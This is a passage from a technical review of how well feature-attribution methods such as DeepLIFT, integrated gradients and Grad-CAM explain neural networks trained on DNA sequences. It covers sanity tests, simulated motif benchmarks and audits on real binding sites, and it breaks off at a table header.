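Remove and retrain, or ROAR, replaces the highest-scoring features with filler in every training and test example, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered data. Because this network is trained on inputs containing the filler, the altered test inputs shouldn't be unfamiliar to it. A large fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the scores identified informative features.

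However, the new network may not use the same features as the one being explained. In the GC example, suppose a correct map leads the test to remove so many Gs and Cs that their number no longer predicts binding. The new network could then learn to recognize what remains of GATAA and classify the sequences just as well. Its high accuracy would make the map look wrong, even though the map correctly identified what the original network used. ROAR therefore mainly tests whether a map is true of the data.

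The pattern of removed features can also reveal the label. If a scoring method marks the centre of bound sequences and the edges of unbound ones, a new network can learn to predict the label from the position of the blanks. Accuracy then stays high even if the removed letters were essential. The test also takes a lot of computation, because each scoring method needs a new network for every fraction of features removed. Comparing six methods at five fractions, with three training runs each, would mean training 90 networks.

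### Randomizing the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer, and comparing the new map with the original. This test requires no ground truth and no removal of features. Randomizing the weights changes the prediction, so a map that explains the prediction should change too. According to *When Explanations Lie*, guided backpropagation gives the same map after the last layer has been randomized. Such a map cannot explain the prediction, because the last layer determines which class the network chooses.

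*When Explanations Lie* extended the test to more methods, using 200 images on each of three convolutional networks. The deconvnet, several common versions of LRP and four related methods also failed. Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed the test.

Many of the failures come from multiplying nonnegative numbers over many layers. One version of LRP, for example, passes relevance only through positive terms:

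Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺] · Rⱼ

Here (z)⁺ means max(0, z). Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends ⅔ of its relevance to one unit below and ⅓ to the other. The explanation for one class starts with relevances of (1, 0) and the explanation for another with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five layers they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the choice of class has almost no effect on the explanation. *When Explanations Lie* gives a VGG-16 example in which the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

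Negative terms can prevent this convergence. For example, a layer that turns (p, q) into (p − q, p + q) keeps (1, 0) and (0, 1) at right angles, no matter how many times it is repeated. Basic LRP includes negative terms and, like gradient × input, does not converge. DeepLIFT's mixing of positive and negative contributions, described earlier, also prevents convergence.

Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. A program that used the weights to generate random scores would pass. The gradient also passes, even though it gives 0 to both inputs of the saturating network.

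A partial change is harder to interpret. *Playing the Network Backward* randomized all the convolutional and linear layers of VGG-16 and computed the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after. The correlation was 0.013 for the gradient, 0.207 for integrated gradients, 0.216 for DeepLIFT with Rescale and 0.341 for LRP. Of the methods in the table above, LRP therefore did worst on this test, although it did best at pixel flipping.

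Some of the remaining similarity probably comes from the photograph. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients multiply by a pixel's difference from its reference, so a pixel close to the reference tends to get a low score from any network. The image's effect can be strong. Kernel SHAP's maps had a rank correlation of only 0.075, but a measure of their edges correlated at 0.868, because the borders of its blocks come from the image.

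The same problem can arise with one-hot encoded DNA. Gradient × input always gives absent letters a score of 0, so 600 of the 800 values for a 200-letter sequence are the same before and after randomization. Comparing absolute values over all 800 would make the maps look similar even if the scores of the letters present were unrelated.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both complete (they satisfy summation-to-delta) and linear (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores), such as integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

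A network with one input shows how this can happen. Compare

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − 0.5)

at x = 1, with a reference of 0. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both networks. This includes DeepLIFT. But at x = 1, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1, because g rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. If a user knows only the score and considers the two networks equally likely, guessing whether a small increase in x raises the output is no better than tossing a coin.

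Running the networks at x = 1.1 answers the question, since f returns 1.1 and g returns 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that users should define exactly what they want to know and then evaluate the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than many complex scoring methods. Their example tasks include describing a model's behaviour near one input and identifying features it should not be using.

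The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail at these tasks, but not that they always do. The gradient isn't complete, and it gives the correct slope for both f and g. A contribution of 1 also correctly describes the whole change from the reference. Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so disagreement is unavoidable. Their claim is broader than the theorem, which is about what users can infer from complete and linear methods.

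*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers the theorem unsurprising, because it interprets the theorem to mean that a linear explanation cannot capture a highly nonlinear model. However, g needs only two ReLUs, so the difficulty can arise in very simple networks. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives its own impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. In the saturating network, this would give the two inputs a joint score of 1, with no need to divide it between them.

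### Agreement between methods and between networks

Agreement between scoring methods is weak evidence that they are right, because many of them share the same fault. In the saturating network, the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation and removing one input at a time all give both inputs a score of 0. Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong, since they may measure different quantities.

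Agreement between retrained networks is more informative, but only about what the networks have in common. If two networks with the same accuracy produce different maps, the scores may be noisy, or the networks may have learned different patterns. Even when the maps agree, the networks may share a mistake, such as counting Gs and Cs because they were all trained on the GC-rich data.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a clear map. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues trained 390 networks on simulated DNA with planted motifs. They kept the 327 with an area under the ROC curve above 0.97, meaning that each ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one more than 97% of the time. For each network, they divided the average score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest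 scores elsewhere. This ratio did not correlate with accuracy.

The choice of activation function and normalization affected the ratio much more. In networks with ordinary training, ReLUs in the first layer and no batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's values), the average ratio was 0.78. With exponential functions in the first layer and batch normalization, it was 2.45. Both groups had an average area under the curve of 0.974. Among good networks, then, accuracy is not a useful way to choose which one to explain. Majdandzic and colleagues included only accurate networks, so the finding doesn't mean that a poor network would give equally good maps.

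Training on deliberately misleading inputs did not help here, although it often gives sharper gradients for images. Without batch normalization, it lowered the average ratio from 0.78 to 0.47 in networks with ReLUs in the first layer, and from 1.72 to 1.15 in those with exponential functions.

Real DNA has no planted motifs, so Majdandzic and colleagues proposed measuring whether a network's scores highlight the same patterns in many sequences. One measure takes the top 10% of positions in each sequence, counts the six-letter words there, and computes how much their frequencies differ from those in the full sequences. The other averages the four letters' scores over three neighbouring positions and measures how tightly the results cluster. Both measures tended to be higher for networks with better ratios.

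The measures can still give the wrong ranking. Among the networks with ordinary training and ReLUs, those with batch normalization had the better average ratio (1.48 compared with 0.78). The word-based measure was also higher for them (1.10 compared with 0.65), but the clustering measure was lower (0.25 compared with 0.41). The comparison covers only 4 networks with batch normalization and 12 without.

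Majdandzic and colleagues also applied the measures to 26 existing networks that predict how accessible DNA is in human cells. The network with the best predictions had a correlation of 0.686 with the experimental data and a clustering measure of 0.257. The network with the highest clustering measure, 0.613, had a correlation of only 0.557. One of these two networks was trained to predict the amount of signal and the other only whether there was a peak. But even among networks trained to predict the amount, the best predictors did not have the highest clustering measures.

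Without ground truth, Majdandzic and colleagues could check these results only by looking for known motifs in the maps. They point out that a network that has learned a few motifs well may appear more consistent than one that has learned many. A network that relied on the same misleading pattern in every sequence could also appear consistent.

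## Do the methods find patterns planted in simulated DNA?

DeepLIFT has recovered motifs planted in simulated DNA better than gradient-based scores, though its developers designed the main tests. The size of its advantage depends on how closely the simulation resembles real regulatory DNA and on the reference input DeepLIFT uses.

### The GATA1 and TAL1 simulation

Shrikumar and colleagues generated random 200-letter sequences and planted motifs for two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. They drew each planted site from a table of letter probabilities, so the sites varied as real ones do. Each sequence received zero to three copies of each motif at random, non-overlapping positions. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither.

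One network learned three yes-or-no tasks at once: whether a sequence contains the GATA1 motif, whether it contains the TAL1 motif, and whether it contains both. It had two convolutional layers, a layer that averages each unit's output over all positions, and one fully connected layer. Sequences with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither were equally common, so the presence of TAL1 gave no information about GATA1 and would not help the network with the GATA1 task.

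For every test sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each match. They measured the strength of a match by its log-odds score, the sum of logarithms described in the first section. Many of the five were weak matches that had arisen by chance, so the test covered letters that should score low as well as letters that should score high. They expected a good method to have these properties, and the same ones with the two motifs exchanged:

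1. TAL1 matches get high scores in the TAL1 task.
2. TAL1 matches get low scores in the GATA1 task.
3. Stronger matches get higher scores.
4. Both motifs get high scores in the "both" task.
5. In the "both" task, a motif scores higher if the sequence also contains the other motif.

Shrikumar and colleagues used the background letter frequencies as the reference for every method, even gradients and guided backpropagation, for which they multiplied the backward signal by the input's difference from that reference. The choice of reference therefore can't explain why the methods' results differ.

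### Missed motifs, wrong motifs and weak matches

Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule in every layer occasionally missed TAL1 in the "both" task. Shrikumar and colleagues counted a strong match as missed if its total score was zero or negative in a sequence that contained both motifs. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately, missed none.

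The network in the DeepLIFT section that computes the smaller of two numbers may explain why. Suppose the fully connected layer computes something like the smaller of the two motifs' strengths, and a sequence has three copies of TAL1 and one of GATA1. GATA1 then limits the output, so gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale would all give TAL1 a score of 0, while RevealCancel would divide the credit equally between the two motifs.

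Guided backpropagation missed no strong TAL1 matches either, but it also gave TAL1 positive scores in the GATA1 task. In the "both" task, its scores for TAL1 were no higher when GATA1 was present. The loss of negative signals could cause the misplaced credit. For example, suppose the GATA1 logit is

max(0, g + t) − max(0, t)

where g and t are the strengths of GATA1 and TAL1. For positive strengths this equals g, so TAL1 has no effect, and the gradient for t is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation discards the −1 and gives t a gradient of 1.

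Gradient × input and guided backpropagation also showed the threshold problem. Their scores jumped when the log-odds score of a match reached about 7, and rose little for stronger matches. Scores from the other methods rose more gradually. As in the earlier example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, the jump inflated the scores and could make a weak match look important. In one sequence, for example, the background happened to contain CAGTTG, which differs by one letter from CAGATG, the core of the TAL1 motif.

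Such near misses are common. With this simulation's letter frequencies, one strand of a random 200-letter sequence contains an average of about 0.04 copies of CAGATG and about 0.8 words that differ from it by a single letter. A method that overrates weak matches will therefore often highlight letters outside the planted patterns.

RevealCancel worked best when it was used only in the fully connected layer, with Rescale used in the convolutional layers to suppress noise. It helps most in the fully connected layer because the network combines the evidence for the two motifs there.

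Even with this setting, the scores fell into tiers, because several copies of TAL1 in one sequence shared the credit for its presence.

This simulation shows the kinds of error each method can make, but it shows less clearly how much those errors matter overall. Shrikumar and colleagues judged most of the properties from scatter plots, and the main number summarizing performance is the proportion of TAL1 matches missed.

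Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, added decoys to a test of this kind. They trained a network to recognize sequences containing both ELF1 and SIX5 motifs, and scattered AP1 and TAL1 motifs through all the sequences regardless of label. The network classified every validation sequence correctly. To find which motifs it combined, they replaced one motif's letters with background frequencies and measured how much another motif's importance score changed. Only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 showed a large change. Gradient × input gave the same result as DeepLIFT, so the test was too easy to distinguish the two.

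### Sequences closer to real DNA

In real regulatory DNA, certain motifs tend to occur together, and many lie near the centre of the active region. The same motifs also occur in inactive sequences. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, preserved these features by starting from real DNA:

1. They took 400-letter sequences centred on sites where the DNA is accessible in one cell type. For the negative set, they took sites accessible only in other cell types. They then used HOMER, a motif discovery program, to find motifs that were more common in the positive set.
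2. They used FIMO, a program that searches for known motifs, to locate matches in both sets. They kept motifs that had at least 1,000 matches in the positive set and were at least 1.25 times as dense there, counting central matches more heavily.
3. They shuffled each positive sequence while preserving its counts of neighbouring letter pairs, and put the motif matches back at their original positions with their original letters.
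4. For each negative sequence, they shuffled a randomly chosen positive sequence and inserted the negative sequence's motif matches at their original positions.
5. They ran FIMO again to mark both the planted motifs and any that the shuffling had created by chance.

The shuffling destroys motifs that HOMER missed, which could otherwise influence the network without appearing in the ground truth. Using positive sequences as the background for negative ones removes any overall difference in GC content, so a network can't succeed by counting Gs and Cs the way the hypothetical network in the previous section did.

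Prakash and colleagues built a dataset for each of five human cell types. They fine-tuned two networks already trained on real DNA, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, on each dataset. The table shows how well the networks classified the test sequences. AuROC is the area under the ROC curve, and random guessing gives 0.5. AuPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, which roughly averages the share of correct calls among the sequences called positive. Random guessing gives an auPRC equal to the fraction of positives.

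| Cell type | Fraction of positives | DeepSEA, auROC | Basset, auROC | DeepSEA, auPRC | Basset, auPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A549 | 0.134 | 0.812 | 0.785 | 0.475 | 0.443 |
| GM12878 | 0.085 | 0.800 | 0.767 | 0.403 | 0.364 |
| H1 | 0.095 | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.505 | 0.462 |
| HepG2 | 0.129 | 0.795 | 0.777 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| K562 | 0.156 | 0.824 | 0.783 | 0.535 | 0.475 |

They also trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, for each cell type. It compared sequences by the short, gapped words they share.

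They tested 19 variants of six scoring methods: in silico mutagenesis, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, and GkmExplain, which scores letters for the support vector machine. For each sequence, they ranked the 400 positions by absolute score and computed the auPRC for distinguishing motif positions from the rest. They then averaged the auPRC over the 10,000 training sequences per cell type that the DeepSEA network most confidently classified as positive.

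### DeepLIFT and in silico mutagenesis

DeepLIFT tended to recover the planted motifs best, with in silico mutagenesis second. The DeepSEA networks gave the best results and were also the more accurate classifiers. GkmExplain did almost as well as the best scores for Basset, so Prakash and colleagues recommend training a support vector machine as a baseline.

They were surprised that DeepLIFT did better than in silico mutagenesis, which measures the network's actual response to each mutation. One explanation is saturation, where changing a single letter may not disrupt a site enough to affect the output. They suggest investigating this by mutating several neighbouring letters at once. Another possibility is that the network correctly ignores some planted sites because they lack the necessary context. In that case, in silico mutagenesis describes the network accurately, and the mistake is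 to assume that every planted site matters.

RevealCancel made much less difference here than in the GATA1 and TAL1 simulation. DeepLIFT did about equally well with Rescale in every layer as with RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, though RevealCancel had a slight advantage on Basset. This is reassuring for users of software that offers only Rescale. But the measure averages over all motif positions in 10,000 sequences, so an occasional failure like the missed TAL1 sites could go unnoticed.

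### Why Grad-CAM failed

Grad-CAM, a method from computer vision, did poorly on these sequences. It assigns one weight to each channel of a convolutional layer, where a channel is a single detector applied at every position:

αₖ = (1/L) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ

scoreᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖᵢ)

Here y is the logit, Aₖᵢ is the output of detector k at position i, and L is the number of positions. The weight αₖ is the average derivative over the whole sequence, so Grad-CAM gives detector k's output the same weight at every position.

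Suppose a detector finds its motif at positions 1 and 3, but only the one at position 3, near the centre, affects the prediction:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector output | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Derivative of the logit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient × detector output | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (weight 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Multiplying the output at each position by the derivative there identifies the site that matters. Grad-CAM gives both sites the same score because it averages the derivatives first. For the same reason, it gives a motif that matters only beside a partner the same weight everywhere.

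Prakash and colleagues first applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, as is usual for photographs. The results were poor, possibly because that layer's map is too coarse for short motifs. Using the first layer instead did not solve the problem, especially for DeepSEA, whose first-layer detectors cover only 8 letters, compared with 19 in Basset. A shorter detector is less able to match a whole motif by itself, so the importance of its output depends more on which other detectors activate nearby.

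Using the derivative at each position instead of the average greatly improved the first-layer scores for DeepSEA. For Basset, it improved them a lot in three cell types and a little in GM12878, but made them slightly worse in K562. DeepLIFT scores for the first layer were consistently better still, and sometimes recovered motifs better than DeepLIFT scores for the input letters. Prakash and colleagues leave open why scores can get worse closer to the input.

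*Deep neural networks identify sequence context features predictive of transcription factor binding* (Zheng, Lamkin and colleagues, 2021) reported an earlier simulation in which first-layer Grad-CAM scores were multiplied by the gradient at the input. This version performed well on 1,000-letter sequences in which the network only had to detect a TAL1 motif at a random position. Prakash and colleagues suspect that single eight-letter detectors could recognize the motif's six-letter core. If so, neither position nor context mattered, and averaging did Grad-CAM little harm. But the same version did poorly when Prakash and colleagues tried it on their more realistic sequences.

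### Integrated gradients and the choice of reference

Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient × input, even though it was designed to correct for saturation. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the mixtures of letters that occur along the straight path between two one-hot sequences. Using too few points along that path was not the cause, because 10 and 20 points gave nearly identical results.

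To check this, they plotted the logits of A549 sequences at several stages between a shuffled copy and the original. The logits did not change smoothly, and sometimes moved away from their final values. The slopes at those stages contribute to the scores, although they have little to do with either sequence. This makes the explanation plausible, but a stronger test would be to use a different path on the same networks and see whether motif recovery improved.

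With 20 points and 20 references, integrated gradients also takes 400 backward passes per sequence, compared with 20 for DeepLIFT.

The choice of reference affected DeepLIFT's results more than the choice between Rescale and RevealCancel. Averaging over shuffled copies of the input sequence consistently gave better results than using zeros or background frequencies. More copies helped, but the improvement levelled off after about 20, so that is a sensible number to use.

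The design of the simulation may exaggerate this advantage. Prakash and colleagues made the background of every sequence by shuffling real DNA, and their shuffled references preserve the same letter-pair counts. The references therefore resemble the simulated background more closely than they would the DNA around real motifs. The benchmark also predates Majdandzic and colleagues' gradient correction, which might have improved the results for gradient × input.

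### Simulators with more control

A newer program, *seqgra* (Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford, 2022), makes it easier to vary one feature of the DNA at a time. It generates sequences from a file of rules, where a user can specify the letter frequencies, the motifs, their positions, their order and the spacing between them. For example, two classes can contain the same two motifs and differ only in which comes first, so a network can't succeed by detecting either motif alone. The program marks every position as part of a rule or part of the background, but the network isn't given these marks during training.

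seqgra includes DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and several other scoring methods, although its authors used it mainly to compare network designs. In one experiment, they trained two networks on laboratory binding data for SOX2 and POU5F1, whose binding sites lie close together. For a convolutional network designed to detect such pairs, integrated gradients highlighted almost only motif positions. For a simple fully connected network, which predicted binding less well, the same method also highlighted much of the background. A poor map can therefore result from the network rather than from the scoring method.

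*inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers further control over the number of motif copies, their orientation and how often particular motifs occur together. It can generate new motifs that are more or less sharply defined, and can make two motifs overlap. It can also modify real DNA, for example by masking known binding sites, so researchers can test the effect of a single site against a natural background.

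In a demonstration, Ferenc and colleagues inserted GATA and TAL motifs into 1,000 shuffled genomic sequences and ran them through a network with separate outputs for GATA, TAL and both. The insertions raised the corresponding outputs, though less for TAL, probably because the inserted motif differed slightly from the version used in training. In one sequence, DeepLIFT highlighted the appropriate motifs for each output. One example is too few for a benchmark, but inserting a motif and then scoring it is a useful check because it shows how much the network responds to that motif.

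### Problems with planted motifs as ground truth

A network may solve a task without using every planted motif. In the GATA1 and TAL1 simulation, one copy of TAL1 is enough to determine the label for the TAL1 task, so a network could ignore the second and third copies. *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework*, which also used simulated motif combinations, found that networks learned the relevant combinations only in certain settings with carefully defined training data.

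This problem is probably greater in the benchmark by Prakash and colleagues, since their networks were far from perfect classifiers and may have missed some of the motifs. Their measure also treats every letter in a motif as equally important. A low score for the variable fourth letter of the GATA1 motif would therefore count as an error, even if the network is right to give that letter little weight. These errors affect all the methods, but not necessarily equally.

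The DeepSEA and Basset networks were pretrained on real DNA, so they may still have responded to motifs that the simulation did not plant. If one of these motifs appeared by chance in the background sequence, a high score for it would count against the scoring method even though the network had used it.

Chance matches can also make the labels wrong. In the 2016 test with GATA and CAGATG, the network had an auROC of 0.907, and Shrikumar and colleagues traced most of its errors to patterns that arose in the random background. If all four letters are equally likely, a random 200-letter sequence contains GATA about 0.8 times on average. Longer motifs reduce the problem, and running a search program on the finished sequences, as Prakash and colleagues did, at least shows where exact or close matches are.

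The tests are also not independent of DeepLIFT's developers. One of them, Anshul Kundaje, is an author of the 2016 and 2017 DeepLIFT papers, the study by Greenside and colleagues and the benchmark by Prakash and colleagues. Developers know their own method's best settings and may choose tasks that expose the faults it was meant to correct. The 2017 simulation, for example, included a task that required two motifs together, where RevealCancel should help. The later benchmark is more persuasive on this point because it found little benefit from RevealCancel, contrary to its authors' earlier work. Its code and data are public, so other groups can repeat the comparison with different networks, references and definitions of a correct score.

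## Do the methods find binding sites and mutation effects in real DNA?

Importance scores have helped biologists find motifs that later experiments supported, but in some tests on real DNA the scores missed nearly all the known binding sites. Much of the difference seems to come from what the networks learned and how the tests were designed.

### The 2026 audit

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five scoring methods from other groups, using three networks and five regulatory proteins. Three were DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis. The fourth, LIME, hides random parts of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs. The fifth, the categorical Jacobian, measures how a change at one position alters the letters the network predicts at every other position. Zhou and colleagues averaged the absolute size of these effects to get one score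 per position.

The networks were DNABERT-2 (a transformer), HyenaDNA (which uses convolutions and gates) and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3, a hybrid design). All three had already learned general patterns from unlabelled DNA. Zhou and colleagues trained them further to predict whether a protein binds a stretch of DNA, using about 289,000 sequences from ENCODE, a public collection of genome experiments. They kept chromosome 9 for testing and took the positions of known binding sites from the UniBind database.

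They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases because they considered the two motifs long and distinctive. They chose SP1 and TBP to see whether the methods would find the binding sites or only reflect the overall mix of letters. They chose GATA1 because its motif is short and variable.

NTv3's accuracy ranged from 0.853 for TBP to 0.950 for CTCF, but DNABERT-2 reached only 0.587 for MAX. Averages over all the networks therefore include explanations of DNABERT-2, which had learned little about MAX.

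### How far the methods agreed

Zhou and colleagues first compared the methods' absolute scores for the same predictions. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. The correlation between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian was −0.021, which is not surprising because the categorical Jacobian describes the network's predictions of letters, not its prediction of binding.

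Two methods can agree about the binding site and still have a low rank correlation. The sequences were 512 letters long, and most letters probably had little effect. If two methods chose the same 20 letters as most important and ranked the other 492 at random, their rank correlation would be only about 0.11.

The overlap between the top 20 positions is more informative. Zhou and colleagues measured it with the Jaccard similarity, the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in either. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, while random lists would have a similarity of about 0.02. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions have a similarity of 13/27, or 0.48, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients shared about two thirds of their top positions. Zhou and colleagues misread the measure when they conclude that the methods agree on fewer than half of the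 most important positions.

The other pairs agreed less, so someone who used only one method could still have got a very different map from another.

### Deletion and known binding sites

In the deletion test, Zhou and colleagues replaced letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, in the order of importance each method gave. For CTCF on NTv3, the network's output fell fastest with in silico mutagenesis, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. It fell most slowly with DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian. Across all five proteins, integrated gradients usually had the best deletion result on NTv3, though its results varied widely between sequences.

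For SP1 and TBP, the area under the deletion curve was close to 1 for every method, so removing the top positions barely lowered the output. Insertion also worked much worse for SP1 than for the other proteins. This would fit a network that uses letters scattered over the whole sequence, so that no small set of positions matters much.

To compare the scores with known binding sites, Zhou and colleagues found the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured what fraction of the annotated motif it covered. On NTv3, the median fraction was above 0.5 for CTCF with every method. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, except that the categorical Jacobian's median for GATA1 was near zero. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all the overlaps were close to zero.

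### Was the method or the network at fault?

In the preprint *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) examined the same five proteins with their own versions of HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2. They used only integrated gradients, so their results do not directly explain DeepLIFT's performance. But the results suggest that the networks for SP1 and TBP had not learned to rely on the binding sites.

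Their strongest evidence is the networks' output on random DNA. If a network relies on the binding site, its output for a random sequence should usually be low. The table shows the average output for bound and random sequences, and how much the highest-scoring stretch overlaps the known site.

| Protein | Motif length | Output, bound DNA | Output, random DNA | Average overlap | Overlap by chance |
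|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.797 | 0.303 | 0.586 | 0.070 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.950 | 0.718 | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.339 | 0.036 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.745 | 0.983 | 0.013 | 0.053 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.009 | 0.048 |

For TBP and SP1, the networks gave random DNA a higher output than DNA that the protein binds. They may have mainly recognized features of unbound DNA and treated everything else as bound. Low scores at the binding site would then accurately reflect how the network works, but they wouldn't help a biologist find the site.

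Han and Kim also trained classifiers on counts of short DNA words, which don't record where the words occur. The best of these came within 0.095 of the full network's area under the ROC curve for TBP and SP1, but the gap was 0.319 for CTCF. This evidence is weaker because the short words can include pieces of the motif. A classifier based only on GC content did little better than chance for any of the proteins, so the networks must have used something subtler than the number of Gs and Cs. The planned contrast between SP1 as a GC-rich case and TBP as an AT-rich one also failed, because the bound sequences for both were about 58% G and C.

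In the deletion test for TBP and SP1, removing the positions that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the output more than removing random positions. The differences were large, at 1.19 standard deviations for TBP and 1.02 for SP1. Integrated gradients therefore found letters that affected these networks' output, even though it missed the binding sites.

A faulty network can't explain all the results. For MAX, the network's output was almost the same for random and bound DNA, yet on average a third of the motif lay within the highest-scoring stretch. A faulty network also can't explain why several methods gave different maps for the same network.

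Retraining also changed the results. Han and Kim trained the GATA1 network five times from different random starts. The networks classified sequences almost equally well, but the overlaps, after correction for chance, were 0.49, 0.48, 0.49, 0.32 and 0.27. The first three runs alone would have understated this variation. A small difference between two methods on one trained network is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

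### What counts as chance?

An overlap of 0.05 may be no better than a guess. If a stretch of length L falls at random in a window of length N, its expected overlap with a motif of the same length is

L / (N − L + 1)

With N = 512, this is 19/494, or 0.038, for CTCF and 10/503, or 0.020, for MAX. Binding sites tend to lie near the centre of the window, so a guess that favours the centre does better. The chance values in the table include this advantage. To put proteins on the same scale, Han and Kim subtract the chance level and divide by one minus the chance level, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect recovery. The rescaled values are 0.555 for CTCF, 0.479 for GATA1, 0.314 for MAX, and about −0.04 for TBP and SP1.

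Han and Kim say that this correction overturns Zhou and colleagues' grouping of the proteins. The correction is sensible, but it makes little difference here. GATA1 was already ahead of MAX before the correction, and TBP and SP1 were far behind the other three. Even in the original audit, MAX, supposedly an easy case, did about as badly as GATA1. The annotations help to explain why, since their GATA1 sites are 11 letters long, one letter longer than their MAX sites.

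Han and Kim describe the overlap figures in one place as measurements on their own networks and in another as values read from the earlier study's plot. The first description is more likely to be right, because their repeated training runs gave similar values.

### Absolute values, tokens and masking

Zhou and colleagues converted all scores to absolute values before comparing the methods. This treats a letter that lowers the prediction as if it supported binding, and it can hide a real site among noisy scores. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every score, and a 19-letter site raises each of its scores by 1. The site's total is then 4.4 standard deviations above the average stretch, but only about 2.7 with absolute values, because the noise no longer cancels out. They don't say whether they also used absolute values in the overlap test, but if they did, weaker sites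 would have been harder to find.

DNABERT-2 poses a further problem because it groups DNA letters into tokens. A 512-letter sequence becomes about 112 tokens, each covering between four and five letters on average. A token's score therefore has to be spread over several letters, which blurs the edges of a short motif.

Masking a letter can also split a token. Han and Kim found that replacing 20 random letters with N increased the average number of tokens from 112 to 142, and replacing 50 increased it to 186. A deletion test on DNABERT-2 therefore both removes letters and changes how the network reads the remaining DNA. HyenaDNA reads single letters, so the same test leaves the tokens for the remaining DNA unchanged. Masking whole tokens in DNABERT-2 and the same total number of letters in HyenaDNA can make the comparison fairer.

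Even without this problem, N may not be neutral. Han and Kim's CTCF network gave an output of 0.596 for a sequence of all Ns, so it would classify that sequence as bound. In their deletion test, the output started at 0.676, fell to 0.555 after 32 letters were removed, and then rose to 0.767 after 128. At first, removing random letters lowered the output more than removing the highest-scoring letters. For this network, the area under the curve is a poor measure of whether the scores are right.

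The fully masked outputs for the other four proteins were between 0.032 and 0.200, so only one protein had the problem. Han and Kim also didn't test NTv3, the network for which Zhou and colleagues reported their main deletion results. One forward pass through NTv3 on an all-N sequence would show whether its deletion curves have the same problem.

### How did the audit run DeepLIFT?

Zhou and colleagues do not say which reference, rules or software they used for DeepLIFT. In the simulations described earlier, the choice of reference mattered more than the choice between Rescale and RevealCancel, and averaging over shuffled sequences worked best. A poor reference could therefore partly explain DeepLIFT's weak deletion result in the audit.

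The rules matter even more on these networks than on ordinary convolutional ones, because transformers and HyenaDNA both multiply signals together. Software without a DeepLIFT rule for products would have mixed DeepLIFT with gradient × difference, and Zhou and colleagues do not report checking summation-to-delta. The audit is therefore a reason for caution about applying DeepLIFT to new architectures without such checks. It is weaker evidence about DeepLIFT on a convolutional network with shuffled references.

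### Mutations at translation start sites

Known binding sites show where a protein binds, but not which letters a network's prediction depends on. Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) used mutations to address this in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*. Their network was built to detect translation start sites, where a cell begins to build a protein from a genetic message. These sites contain the letters ATG, usually within a longer pattern called the Kozak sequence.

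They took 1,195 start sites that the network had classified correctly and made every single-letter mutation at 200 positions, leaving the ATG unchanged. Of the 717,000 mutants, 18,682 changed the network's prediction from "start site" to "not a start site". For each of these, they computed scores with seven methods and checked whether the highest score lay in the mutated codon (a group of three letters that the cell reads together). If the mutation was in the Kozak sequence, a highest score anywhere in that sequence counted as correct.

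| Method | All mutations | Kozak sequence | New stop codon | Other mutations after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
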